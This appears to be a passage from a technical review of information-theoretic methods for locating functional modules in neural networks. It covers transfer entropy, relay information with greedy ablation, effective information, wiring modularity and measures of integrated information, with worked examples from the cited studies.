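With a weight of 0.5 from X to Y and no other inputs, the score is 0.16 bits. Adding other inputs changes the score even though the link from X to Y stays the same. If X has four inputs of its own, each with weight 0.5, X varies more and the score rises to 0.29 bits. If Y has the four extra inputs instead, they make Y harder to predict from X alone, and the score falls to 0.08 bits.

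Novelli and colleagues tested the full version of this result on 10,000 simulated networks of 100 units, in which a few units had many connections and most had few. Every link had the same weight, yet the average scores differed by up to a factor of three. Links from hubs to sparsely connected units scored higher than links in the opposite direction. Adding up outgoing scores is therefore a risky way to identify broadcasting hubs, since a unit can have high outgoing scores because it *receives* many connections.

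Small patterns of connections, called motifs, also affect transfer entropy. If a third unit drives both X and Y, or a second path leads from X to Y, the extra connections can reinforce the direct link and raise its transfer entropy. These motifs are common inside densely connected groups. In rings of 100 units with equal positive weights, average transfer entropy between linked units was highest when neighbours were densely connected, and fell as links were rewired at random. The researchers conclude that links inside a module should be easier to infer than links between modules.

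This bias could help an algorithm find modules, but it would also make them look more separate than they are. It may not apply to artificial networks, because negative weights let the motifs lower a score as well as raise it, and trained networks usually have many negative weights. When Novelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with random logic gates instead of linear units, the effect reversed, and random rewiring raised average transfer entropy. An earlier study suggested that long links bring a unit information its neighbours don't already have. The number of inputs had a similar effect in both kinds of network.

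False links can also distort a map of modules. When a common driver creates a false link between two units, the map shows a triangle where the real wiring has only two links, so the group looks more tightly clustered than it is. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, warn that even a few false links can severely distort measures of a network's structure. They compared this distortion in pairwise and multivariate methods, using activity simulated on two maps of macaque brain connections and on artificial networks, some of which were modular.

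### Networks with built-in modules

Simulations with known modules show that average transfer entropy can't reveal how modular a network is. In *Balanced Information Storage and Transfer in Modular Spiking Neural Networks*, Mediano and Shanahan (2018) simulated eight modules of 100 excitatory neurons each, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and a shared pool of 200 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. At first, no excitatory connection linked two modules. The researchers then redirected a growing fraction of the connections to random targets until the modules no longer existed.

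They calculated the transfer entropy between each pair of modules, conditional on the other six, then averaged the results. The average was low for both separate modules and random wiring, and peaked in between. Little information passed between separate modules. With random wiring, the activity of all eight groups rose and fell together, so one group's past added nothing to what the others already provided. A low average could therefore mean either that the modules are independent or that there are no modules. Total correlation could distinguish these two cases, because it was much lower for the separate modules than for the random network.

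The choice of estimator mattered most when the network was modular. Mediano and Shanahan compared the Gaussian formula for mutual information with the KSG estimator. The two estimates nearly agreed in the random network, but the Gaussian estimate was consistently too low when the modules were distinct, because one active module then suppressed the others and made the relationship far from linear.

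The result also depends on whether transfer entropy is measured between single neurons or whole modules. *Optimal interplay between synaptic strengths and network structure enhances activity fluctuations* (Pena, Lima and colleagues, 2019) started with a random network of 131,072 neurons and divided it into two modules, then four, and so on up to 512. At each division, most of the connections between modules were rewired to lie within modules. With strong connections, average transfer entropy between pairs of neurons was about the same for one module as for 512, but between whole modules it peaked when the network had 64 modules.

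The result for pairs is less damaging to the method than it looks. Pena and colleagues chose 10,000 pairs at random, and with 512 modules only about 20 of these would have had both neurons in the same module. Community detection depends on which pairs have high scores, and an average discards that information. The peak at 64 modules also shows that the modules that exchange the most information need not be the most independent, which is a different difficulty. Mutual information between neighbouring modules kept falling as the number of modules rose beyond 16, which suggests that the modules were becoming more separate.

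### The case for multivariate transfer entropy

Defenders of transfer entropy describe it as a measure of predictive transfer, not of causal effect, and don't claim that it recovers a wiring diagram. In Lizier and Rubinov (2013), *Inferring effective computational connectivity using incrementally conditioned multivariate transfer entropy*, the aim is a minimal circuit model that can reproduce the recorded activity. By this standard, a missing link is not always an error. If two sources always have the same value, a model with only one of them predicts as well as one with both.

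They also attribute many of the failures to the pairwise version. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator of transfer entropy* (2025) notes that earlier studies of spiking neurons analyzed one pair of neurons at a time. Researchers often call the resulting maps "functional networks" and reserve "effective network" for a minimal model that takes the other recorded units into account.

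The multivariate version performs much better in simulations. In *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that adds sources to each target one at a time and controls the number of false positives. With 10,000 time samples, precision, recall and specificity all averaged above 98%, though performance was worse with shorter recordings. Precision, the share of reported links that are real, was below half in the evolved circuits. Recall is the share of real links that are reported, and specificity is the share of absent links correctly left out.

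A language model can easily generate 10,000 tokens, so recording length is a smaller obstacle than the number of units. A thousand heads form 999,000 directed pairs, and an algorithm has to test many of them at several delays and against many shuffled copies. With so many tests, a threshold strict enough to exclude false links can also reject a weak but real influence.

Adding sources one at a time still misses an exact XOR, because neither source improves the prediction by itself and the algorithm stops before it tests them together. It can find a joint influence only if at least one of the sources has a detectable effect at an earlier step. The bias due to surrounding wiring also remains, because the algorithm begins by calculating pairwise scores.

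Networks with backup routes are also difficult to analyze. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses work by Kispersky and colleagues on neural circuits that keep functioning when their properties change. They found that the mechanisms behind this robustness make Granger causality fail. Artificial networks trained with dropout could plausibly cause the same problem.

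### A microprocessor as a test case

A correct map of influence may still not explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know its modules and what each one does. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit operates on them, and a decoder turns instructions into control signals. A simulation of the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall provided the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire.

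Their methods included Granger causality, which they used to estimate connections from the chip's activity. They judged that the methods as a group revealed interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully describe the chip's hierarchy of information processing. Noise and missing data can't explain this failure, because the chip is deterministic and the recording was complete. Other researchers had clustered the wiring diagram, which sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

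Jonas and Kording wanted to know how small circuit elements produce computation, which is a more demanding goal than finding modules. A method could draw the right boundary around the arithmetic unit without revealing that it adds numbers. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against treating a transfer entropy map as an explanation than against using transfer entropy to find modules.

Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time to see which of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because they perform simple functions, such as adding two bits, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative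 if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once.

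## Finding the units a task depends on, and checking by removing them

Mutual information and transfer entropy between units do not measure whether the units matter to the network's task. Two units can share a lot of information that is irrelevant to the network's answer. To find the part of a network that a task needs, researchers have to include the correct answer in the calculation, then remove that part and check whether performance on the task drops.

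### Relay information

Hintze and Adami treat a classifier as a channel that carries information about the label from input to output. All of this information has to pass through the hidden layer, so they ask how much of it goes through a given set of hidden units. They call this amount the set's relay information:

$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};\, X_{\text{out}};\, Y_R \mid Y_0).$$

Here $X_{\text{in}}$ is the image's label, $X_{\text{out}}$ is the network's answer, $Y_R$ is the set in question and $Y_0$ is all the other hidden units. The information among three variables is the mutual information between two of them, minus whatever remains of it once the third is known. Written out, the definition becomes

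$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}} \mid Y_0) - I(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}} \mid Y_0, Y_R).$$

The second term conditions on the whole hidden layer, which determines the answer, so this term is zero, or close to zero if the activity was first reduced to 0s and 1s. Relay information is therefore the information that the answer and the label still share once the state of every other hidden unit is known.

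Suppose a network correctly sorts every input into one of four equally likely classes, coded by two bits A and B. Unit 1 holds A, unit 2 holds B, and unit 3 is always 0. Units 1 and 2 each relay 1 bit, and unit 3 relays nothing. If unit 3 instead copies unit 1, neither of those two units relays anything by itself, because the other already reveals A, but together they still relay 1 bit.

XOR gives the opposite result. When a two-class label is the XOR of two hidden units, each unit shares 0 bits with the label but relays the full bit. Relay information can therefore reveal partners that a pairwise map misses, but it can miss individual units in a group of near-copies, whereas a pairwise map favours such units.

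The same formula works for one digit at a time. Hintze and Adami replace the label with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image is a 7, and the network's answer with the output unit for 7. If a tenth of the images are 7s, a set of units can relay at most 0.47 bits about this question.

### Removing one unit at a time

A hidden layer of 20 units has 1,048,575 possible sets. To avoid scoring them all, Hintze and Adami use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead:

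1. Start with all the units in the set.
2. For each unit, calculate how much relay information the set would have without it.
3. Discard the unit whose removal costs the least.
4. Repeat with the remaining units until none is left.

For 20 units, the greedy algorithm takes only 210 calculations. It ran in about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, while scoring every set took about 24 hours. Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy algorithm could handle 1,000 units in 24 hours, though a layer that large would also need enough images to estimate its entropy.

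They justify the shortcut with a short proof. The information lost by removing two units is the loss from removing the first, plus the loss from then removing the second. The second loss can't be negative, so removing a pair never loses less information than removing either unit alone. But the algorithm also assumes that the best set of three units lies inside the best set of four, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

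Identical units cause problems here too. Either of the two can be removed first without loss, so the choice is arbitrary, yet the remaining unit then appears important and the removed one useless. Hintze and Adami's analysis of this case leaves out the conditioning on discarded units. With that conditioning, even the remaining unit would score zero, because its discarded copy contains the same information.

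In the exhaustive search, fewer than 0.9% of sets did as well as the algorithm's choice or better. This is a good result, but there are 184,756 ways to choose ten units from 20, so up to about 1,660 sets could match or beat the algorithm's choice.

### A classifier with built-in modules

To test the method on known modules, Hintze and Adami trained ten tiny networks to recognise one digit each. Each network had two hidden units and one output. They then joined the networks into a single classifier with 20 hidden units, without further training. The two hidden units from each network connect only to the output for that network's digit. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits at once.

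They gave each unit two scores for each digit. A unit's essentiality is the relay information lost when that unit is removed first. Its importance is the sum of all the losses up to and including its own removal. They added the second score because of cases like XOR, where removing one of the two units destroys all the information, so the other then appears to contribute nothing.

In the assembled network, both scores identified the built-in pairs. One unit also appeared to relay information about the digit 1, which it hadn't been trained to recognise, but its essentiality for that digit was zero. In the ordinary network, information was spread over many units in no apparent order, and units with high importance often had low essentiality, which suggests a lot of redundancy. Hintze and Adami conclude that any modules in this network would overlap heavily, and that it doesn't seem to have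 a modular structure.

The assembled network is an easy test because a pair has no connections to the other nine outputs, so anyone could find the modules from the weights alone. A harder test would use modules that are only partly separate. The importance score is also easy to misread because it rises with every removal. If ten units each contributed 0.1 bits, the first removed would score 0.1 and the last would score 1.0. A few high scores are therefore not evidence that the information is concentrated in a few units.

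Hintze and Adami then silenced sets of units and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each digit. Larger sets relay more information and also do more damage when silenced, so they included set size in the analysis. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage for the assembled network and at least 45% for the ordinary one. These results support the method, though less strongly for the ordinary network, which is the kind people actually use.

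### Why information and ablation can disagree

Some of the gap comes from redundancy, which can make an important unit look unimportant when it is ablated. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) builds redundancy into an artificial system of 24 components whose roles are known. Six components form three redundant pairs. Removing one member of a pair has little effect, but removing both disables the function they serve. Another two components are active parts with an idle duplicate. Removing the active part causes damage, and putting the duplicate in its place repairs that damage.

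Ablating components one at a time would make a redundant pair look like two unimportant components. Testing every pair would reveal the redundancy, but it would take 276 ablations instead of 24. Detecting a function with three copies would require testing triples, of which there are 2,024.

A unit can also be informative without being used. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, call this coincidental prediction. They evolved small networks of logic gates and looked for the smallest sets of units that completely predicted some other unit one step later. Sometimes two sets predicted the same unit equally well. The wiring can rule out a set that has no connection to the target. In one network that had learned to catch falling blocks, the wiring allowed both sets, so Bohm and colleagues couldn't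 determine which one the network used. Silencing one of them might have shown which, but they didn't try this.

Scoring units one by one by their information can also miss units that the network needs. Another of Bohm and colleagues' tasks required a network to repeat bits it had received between one and eight steps earlier. In one network that did this perfectly, the output for the oldest bit depended on two memory units, neither of which shared any information with that bit. The network had combined the bit with the next one by XOR, and later applied the same XOR again to recover the original bit. Bohm and colleagues compare this to encryption with a key. If either unit were stuck at 0, the output would be right only half the time, so silencing the units one by one would find both.

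Finally, silencing a unit can do harm even if other units carry the same information. Suppose units A and B are always equal, and a third unit C computes A minus B, with negative results set to zero. C is always 0, so it carries no information. If we silence B by setting it to 0, C becomes equal to A whenever A is positive, and the units it connects to receive a signal they have never received before. The network's accuracy may fall as a result.

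### Ways to silence a unit

The size of such side effects depends on what replaces the unit's value. Hintze and Adami considered random numbers, but these require choosing a range and send noise through the rest of the network. They also considered a fixed value of 1 or −1, but if a unit is always at 1, fixing it there changes nothing, while fixing it at −1 may change a great deal. Hintze and Adami settled on 0, which has the same effect as deleting the unit and its connections.

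Zero isn't a neutral replacement value either. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for 90% of images and −1 for the rest, and the unit feeds an output with a weight of 2. The table shows how much each method of removing the unit changes what the output receives.

| Replacement value | Change when the unit would be at 1 | Change when it would be at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Its average, 0.8 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
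| 1 | 0 | +4 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Its value for another random image | 0 or −4 | +4 or 0 |

Replacing a unit's value with its average changes little on common images and concentrates the change on rare ones, where the unit's value is unusual. Replacing it with zero disturbs every image equally. If a unit is always at 1, and so has no entropy, setting it to 0 lowers what the output receives by 2 on every image, while setting it to its average changes nothing. Using the unit's value from another image keeps it within its usual range and breaks only its link with the current input, but can still produce combinations of unit values that never occur together.

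None of these methods is correct for every purpose. If setting a unit to zero has a large effect but replacing it with its average has a small one, that suggests the network depends more on the unit's usual level than on the information it carries.

### Relays that move

In recurrent networks, a unit's role can also change from one step to the next. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, applied relay information to plain recurrent networks and to GRUs and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and erase. Each network had 12 recurrent units. One task was to store three bits, and the other was to process input showing a moving block and later output its size, direction and brightness.

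Relay information doesn't apply while a recurrent network is still collecting inputs, because its units then hold a history that isn't part of any finished answer. The researchers therefore had the network hold the information for one to five steps after all of it had arrived, before answering. They calculated relay information during this delay, separately for each of the three things the network had to report.

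To check the results, they set groups of units to zero. They avoided adding noise because a disturbance to one unit reaches all the others at the next step, and because an LSTM's stored values have no fixed range, so the same noise would affect it differently. Silencing the units that relayed block size, for instance, damaged reports of size more than reports of direction or brightness. The separation was only partial, because many units relayed more than one feature and each feature was spread over several units.

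In GRUs and LSTMs, the information settled within about three steps and then mostly stayed in the same units, but in plain recurrent networks it kept moving from unit to unit. A list of the units that hold block size at one step could therefore be wrong at the next, and a map averaged over the whole recording would mix units from different steps. This drift was strong when the researchers trained the plain networks to answer after a fixed delay. When the delay varied, the information stayed in place much as it did in GRUs and LSTMs.

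Hintze and colleagues suggest that the drift is one reason plain recurrent networks do worse on tasks with long delays. They tested only two simple tasks, and didn't check whether preventing the drift improves performance.

### Setting a unit's value instead of observing it

Ablation tests a unit at only one abnormal value, so a more thorough experiment sets the unit to many values and measures how much the rest of the network responds. In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed such a measure, called information flow. It is the mutual information between a source and a target when an experimenter sets the source, so nothing else can have influenced both.

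In the earlier example of a common driver, X and Y both copy Z, but X does so one step sooner, which gives a false transfer entropy of 1 bit from X to Y. If an experimenter sets X at random, Y still follows Z, so the information flow from X to Y is 0.

Information flow can also find an influence that transfer entropy misses because the target is perfectly predictable from its own past. If X normally alternates between 0 and 1 and Y copies it one step later, setting X at random makes Y follow the random values, which gives an information flow of 1 bit.

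Intervening on one unit can still miss its role in an XOR. If Y is the XOR of two random bits and the experimenter sets only one of them, Y stays just as random, so the information flow from that bit to Y is 0. Ay and Polani's measure lets the experimenter fix other units at the same time, and with the second bit fixed the flow is 1 bit, but the experimenter has to know which units to fix. A plain ablation avoids this difficulty because it compares the output with the right answer for each input, and an XOR gate with one input stuck at 0 is wrong half the time.

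### Effective information

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, apply a related measure to whole layers. They set every unit in a layer to random values, independently and with all values equally likely, and calculate the mutual information between that layer and the next:

$$EI = I(L_1; L_2) \quad \text{with } L_1 \text{ set at random.}$$

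They call this effective information. Unlike relay information, it uses no labels or data set. It depends on the weights and activation functions. Like other binned estimates, it also depends on the number of bins, so layers can be compared only if they are measured with the same bins.

As with the binned tanh unit described earlier, the score for a single connection first rises with the weight and then falls, because a very strong connection pushes the target to an extreme. For the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the score peaks at a weight of about 2.72. It peaks at about 1.31 for tanh and at 1 for ReLU. So the largest weight in a network isn't necessarily the most influential.

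Marrow and colleagues split the score into two parts. Sensitivity adds up the effective information of each connection as if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the sensitivity that is lost because connections overlap:

$$EI = \text{sensitivity} - \text{degeneracy}.$$

Suppose two units are each set to 0 or 1 at random, and a third adds them up. Each connection alone would transmit 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. The sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, which gives an effective information of 1.5 bits. The degeneracy is 0.5 bits, because when the sum is 1, either unit could have been the one that was on.

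They followed these quantities during training in small networks. One set learned to classify flowers from the Iris data set, and the other learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 from images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. The images had to be this small because an accurate calculation is slow. Even with six units per layer, they used 10 million random samples. Effective information changed most while the network's error was falling fastest, and was roughly flat once the network had begun to overfit.

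Almost any quantity that depends on the weights would probably show this timing, since the weights also change most while the error is falling. The timing shows that the measure responds to learning, but it doesn't identify what the network has learned. A score for a whole layer also doesn't divide the layer into modules. That would require calculating effective information between smaller groups of units, which was the measure's original purpose.

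### States the network never enters

Marrow and colleagues argue that with random values, any information that reaches the next layer must have been caused by the intervention, just as random assignment in a medical trial rules out other explanations. They add that random values give all possible states equal weight, so the result isn't tied to one data set. They consider this important for understanding how a network will handle data unlike its training examples.

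But most of those states may never occur. The hidden layer of Hintze and Adami's classifier behaves as if it used only about ten of its million or so possible states. Setting the 20 units at random would produce one of ten given states about once in 100,000 tries, so effective information for that layer would almost entirely reflect how the network responds to patterns that no image produces.

Units A, B and C from the earlier example illustrate the problem. In normal operation A and B are always equal, so C is always 0. When A and B are set at random, C is 1 a quarter of the time, and the effective information from A and B to C is 0.81 bits. The connections can transmit that much information, but they transmit none in normal operation.

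New photographs have much in common with old ones, and earlier layers limit how they can affect later layers, so the possibility of new data doesn't justify treating all hidden states as equally likely. But measuring only the states that one data set produces would miss connections that matter for rare inputs. Ay and Polani's information flow is a compromise in which the experimenter sets the source to each value as often as that value normally occurs. This can still produce unrealistic combinations of unit values. Ablation has the same problem whenever it sets a unit to a value that the unit never normally takes.

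Random values suit measurements of what a layer could transmit under any conditions, but values close to the normal ones are better for finding the modules that a trained network uses on its task.

### Modular wiring without specialised function

Looking for modules in the weights alone requires no recording or intervention. However, the modularity score $Q$ was designed for graphs, so researchers must first decide how to represent the neural network as one. If they ignore whether weights are positive or negative, for example, two inputs that cancel each other out count as two strong links.

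The score can also change without any change in the network's outputs. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the outputs stay the same, but the link weights change and so, in general, does $Q$. Effective information has the same weakness, because for a ReLU connection it depends on the size of the weight. A connection with a large weight also transmits no information if the unit feeding it never varies.

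A network with clearly modular wiring may not have modular function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons each. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its module, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules were present. In the main experiment, each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Ideally, each module would identify its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

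They measured specialisation in three ways:

- They trained a separate network to read each digit from each module's activity.
- They trained a network to read the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and recorded the loss.
- They held one digit constant, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's activity remained.

All three measures gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. Because activity and ablation agree here, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

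The formula for $Q$ in these networks helps to explain the sharp rise:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

Each module has 625 possible connections to the other. With about 69 of them in each direction, $Q$ is 0.40. With ten it is 0.484, and with one it is 0.498. Most of the range in which communication is scarce therefore falls within the last few hundredths of the scale. The task requires only a single bit, so 69 connections are more than enough to carry information about each module's digit to the other.

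Specialisation was also stronger when the modules had few neurons, when each had its own input, and when their activity had to pass through a narrow layer on the way to the output. It weakened when the two digits were often the same, because each digit then helped predict the other. When the two modules competed to give the answer, one of them often made all the decisions and learned both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is a division of labour, with one module deciding and the other supplying it with information, but their measures don't count it as specialisation.

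Specialisation also changed as the network ran. With still images, it dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, a module that had not yet received its own digit started to specialise in the other module's digit. The function researchers found for a module therefore depended on when they measured it, as with the drifting information in plain recurrent networks.

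These were small networks with simple tasks, and Béna and Goodman note that $Q$ may not be the best measure of modular wiring. Their finding is a counterexample to the idea that modular wiring is enough to produce specialisation, but it doesn't show how often larger networks have one without the other. They also looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had built, so all three measures would have missed a specialised group made up of some neurons from each.

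## Integrated information and where to draw a module's boundary

Removing a suspected module tests a boundary that researchers have already drawn, but it doesn't show where to draw one. Measures of integrated information (Φ) include a rule for choosing the boundary. Researchers consider a cut that splits the network in two, then predict each side's future from that side's present alone. If these predictions are much worse than predictions from the whole network, the two sides belong together. The best boundary is the cut that loses the least information.

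### Whole minus sum

The simplest version of Φ takes what the whole system's present reveals about its future, and subtracts what each part's present reveals about that part's own future:

$$\varphi = I(X_t;\, X_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(M^k_t;\, M^k_{t+1}).$$

Here $X_t$ is the state of the whole system at time $t$, and $M^k_t$ is the state of part $k$. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, call this whole-minus-sum integrated information.

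Three systems of two units, A and B, show how it works. Each unit is 0 or 1, and all the states a system can be in are equally likely.

| System | Whole | A alone | B alone | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each unit copies itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both units hold the same persistent bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

*All values in bits.*

In the first system, the present state of the pair determines its next state, but a unit's own present state gives no information about its next state. A cut between the units therefore loses all 2 bits. In the second system, each unit's next state can be predicted perfectly from its own present state, so the cut loses nothing. In the third, the pair holds only 1 bit, but the sum counts that bit twice, once for each unit.

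A negative Φ therefore indicates redundancy between the parts. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading the score as net synergy. If Φ is positive, the whole predicts its future better than the parts do separately, but this can also be true when Φ is zero or negative. Suppose A and B exchange one bit at each step and also both hold the same two persistent bits. The exchange contributes +2 and the shared bits contribute −2, so Φ is 0, the same as for two units that never interact.

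This is a problem for drawing boundaries because the lowest-scoring cut can separate near-copies. If A and B hold the same persistent bit, while C and D each hold a bit of their own, the cut between {A, B} and {C, D} scores 0. The cut between A and the other three scores −1, so the rule selects it over the first cut and splits A from its copy. Community detection on mutual information would group A and B together. The next section describes a fix that treats redundancy separately.

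### Searching for the cheapest cut

The minimum information partition is the division of a system that loses the least information. For example, suppose four units, A, B, C and D, sit in a row. At each step, A and B exchange three bits, C and D exchange three bits, and B and C exchange one bit. A and D hold three bits each, and B and C hold four each. If all the bits start random and independent, the whole system carries 14 bits of information about its next state, and a cut loses the bits that would have crossed it.

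| Cut | Information lost (bits) | Entropy of the smaller side (bits) | Loss divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} from {C, D} | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| A from the rest | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B from the rest | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| {A, D} from {B, C} | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| {A, C} from {B, D} | 14 | 7 | 2 |

The cut that loses the least information separates the two pairs. Only one bit passes between them in each direction, so this cut loses 2 bits, which is the system's Φ.

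The last column corrects for size. A single unit can't share much information with the rest of the network, so splitting off one unit often gives the lowest raw loss. Suppose that in a network of 20 independent fair bits, splitting off one unit loses 1 bit and splitting the network into two groups of ten loses 3 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi, who introduced an influential version of Φ in 2008, divide the loss by the entropy of the smaller part (and, if there are more than two parts, also by the number of parts minus one). The scores are then 1 and 0.3, so the split into two groups is chosen. The normalised score is used only to choose the split, and Φ is the raw loss of 3 bits.

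The correction makes Φ unstable. Suppose stronger connections between the groups in the same network raise the loss from 9.9 to 10.1 bits. The normalised loss rises from 0.99 to 1.01, so the cut with the lowest normalised loss now isolates the single unit, and Φ falls from 9.9 bits to 1 bit although the network has become more integrated. With continuous activity, the entropy also depends on the scale of the values, so multiplying every activation by ten could move the boundary.

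The number of possible cuts is a bigger obstacle. Twenty units can be divided into any number of groups in about 52 trillion ways, into two groups in about half a million ways, and into two equal groups in 92,378 ways. Forty units have about 69 billion equal splits, so the number of splits grows much faster than the square of the number of units, which is the rate Mediano and colleagues give for the computation needed to search them. Equal splits need no correction for size, but they can't isolate a module of five units in a network of 20.

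Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. Toker and Sommer use graph methods, including modularity, to suggest a few partitions, and then calculate the loss only for those. This works for networks of hundreds of units, but if the suggestions come from pairwise links, the search can miss a boundary that depends on an XOR group. Hidaka and Oizumi's method finds the two-way split with the least mutual information between its sides without trying every split, but it applies only to information shared at a single moment, not to predictions of the future.

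Another shortcut skips the search and always separates every unit from every other. This quickly gives a score for the whole network but doesn't identify a boundary between groups. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) derives formulas that reduce the computation needed for individual scores.

### Nested and competing modules

The minimum information partition divides a group of units that researchers have already selected. To find modules, they have to search for this partition in every group that might be a module. Twenty units can form more than a million groups of two or more, and testing every two-way cut of every group takes about 1.7 billion calculations.

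The result is usually a list of overlapping candidates. In the four-unit system above, {A, B} and {C, D} each have a Φ of 6 bits. The pair {B, C}, the trios {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, and the whole system each have a Φ of 2 bits. B belongs to five of these six candidates.

One rule is to keep a group only if no overlapping group has a higher Φ, which leaves {A, B} and {C, D} as separate modules. Another is to keep the whole system as well and describe the pairs as modules nested inside a larger, looser one. The first rule assigns each unit to at most one module, which makes the description easy to read but leaves out the exchange between B and C. The calculation doesn't determine which description is better, because both are consistent with the same 14 bits of information flow.

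### Practical versions of Φ disagree

Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on simulated networks whose units add up weighted inputs and random noise. They began with two units, each receiving 0.4 times its own last value plus 0.4 times the other's. They then made the noise in the two units more and more alike without changing the connections.

| Measure | What it measures | As the noise becomes more alike |
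|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information lost by splitting | Falls, then becomes negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty about the past added by splitting | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information available only from the parts together | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based Φ | Loss in reading the past state when ignoring links between parts | Falls to zero |
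| Geometric Φ | Distance to the closest model with those links cut | Stays the same |
| Causal density | Average conditional transfer entropy between units | Falls to zero |

Stochastic interaction rises because it equals whole-minus-sum Φ plus the total correlation between the parts at one moment. If two units both take the value of the same fresh coin toss at each step, their present state doesn't predict their next one, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 0, but stochastic interaction is 1 bit. The main advantage of stochastic interaction is that it can't be negative, but it counts shared noise as integration.

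The measures also ranked six eight-unit networks differently. A network in which every unit was connected to every other scored lowest on all the measures. A one-way ring scored highest on four of them, and a network that earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ scored highest on the other two. A two-way ring came third on some measures and fifth on others.

None of the rankings matched the usual idea of complex wiring. Three of the measures had a correlation of about −0.4 with a standard index of small-world structure, which combines local clusters with short paths across the network. The rankings also depended on coupling strength. With weaker connections, the two networks optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ scored highest on that measure, as expected, but at the strength used for the comparison they scored lower than the ring.

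Mediano and colleagues conclude that integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density best reflect a balance of integration and segregation. These three measures fell as noise became more correlated, rose with stronger coupling, and peaked in random networks with an intermediate number of connections. They describe whole-minus-sum Φ as erratic. However, they compared the measures' values rather than where each measure placed its cuts, and they searched only equal splits. A more direct test of module detection would be to build networks with known modules of different sizes and check which measures recover them.

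### Why the causal Φ is a different quantity

All six measures use a record of what the system does when left alone. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, has its own Φ, which depends on what the system *could* do. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that the theory's calculations treat every state as equally likely beforehand, as effective information does. In practice, an experimenter would have to put the system into each state and see what follows.

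For the two units that copy each other, Φ depends heavily on which states are used, even though the wiring stays the same. Setting the units to all four states equally often gives a Φ of 2 bits. If they start with A at 0 and B at 1 and are then left alone, they alternate, and each unit's present value predicts its own next value. The whole then carries 1 bit and each of the two parts carries 1 bit, so the observed Φ is 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

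Integrated information theory applies to physical matter, so for a language model the calculation would concern the hardware, not the attention heads. The calculation requires considering divisions into any number of parts, every way of grouping the matter into components, and every time scale. Among overlapping pieces of matter, only the one with the highest integrated information remains.

Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has carried out this calculation for a real physical system. The formula isn't well defined if the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one, which is true of brains under most descriptions. A record of attention-head activity has the same problem, because a head draws on many earlier tokens. Barrett and colleagues object to calling the practical measures approximations of the theory's Φ, because an approximation needs a well-defined target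 and a known limit on its error. They prefer "proxy", in the sense that gross domestic product is a proxy for living standards.

This objection matters much less for finding modules than for claims about consciousness. A practical Φ can still be useful for finding cuts that lose little information about a network's activity, provided that it recovers known boundaries.

### Modules that aren't sets of units

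A boundary found with Φ always encloses particular units, but a function may be spread thinly over all of them. In *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2023) look instead for a large-scale process, such as an average of many units, whose future can be predicted as well from its own past as from the full detail. If $X$ is the state of all the units and $Y$ is a quantity calculated from it, $Y$ is dynamically independent when the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is zero. A value above zero measures how far $Y$ is from independence. In their example, the average position and total momentum of a galaxy's stars can be predicted without knowing what any individual star is doing, but most other summaries of the stars can't be predicted this way.

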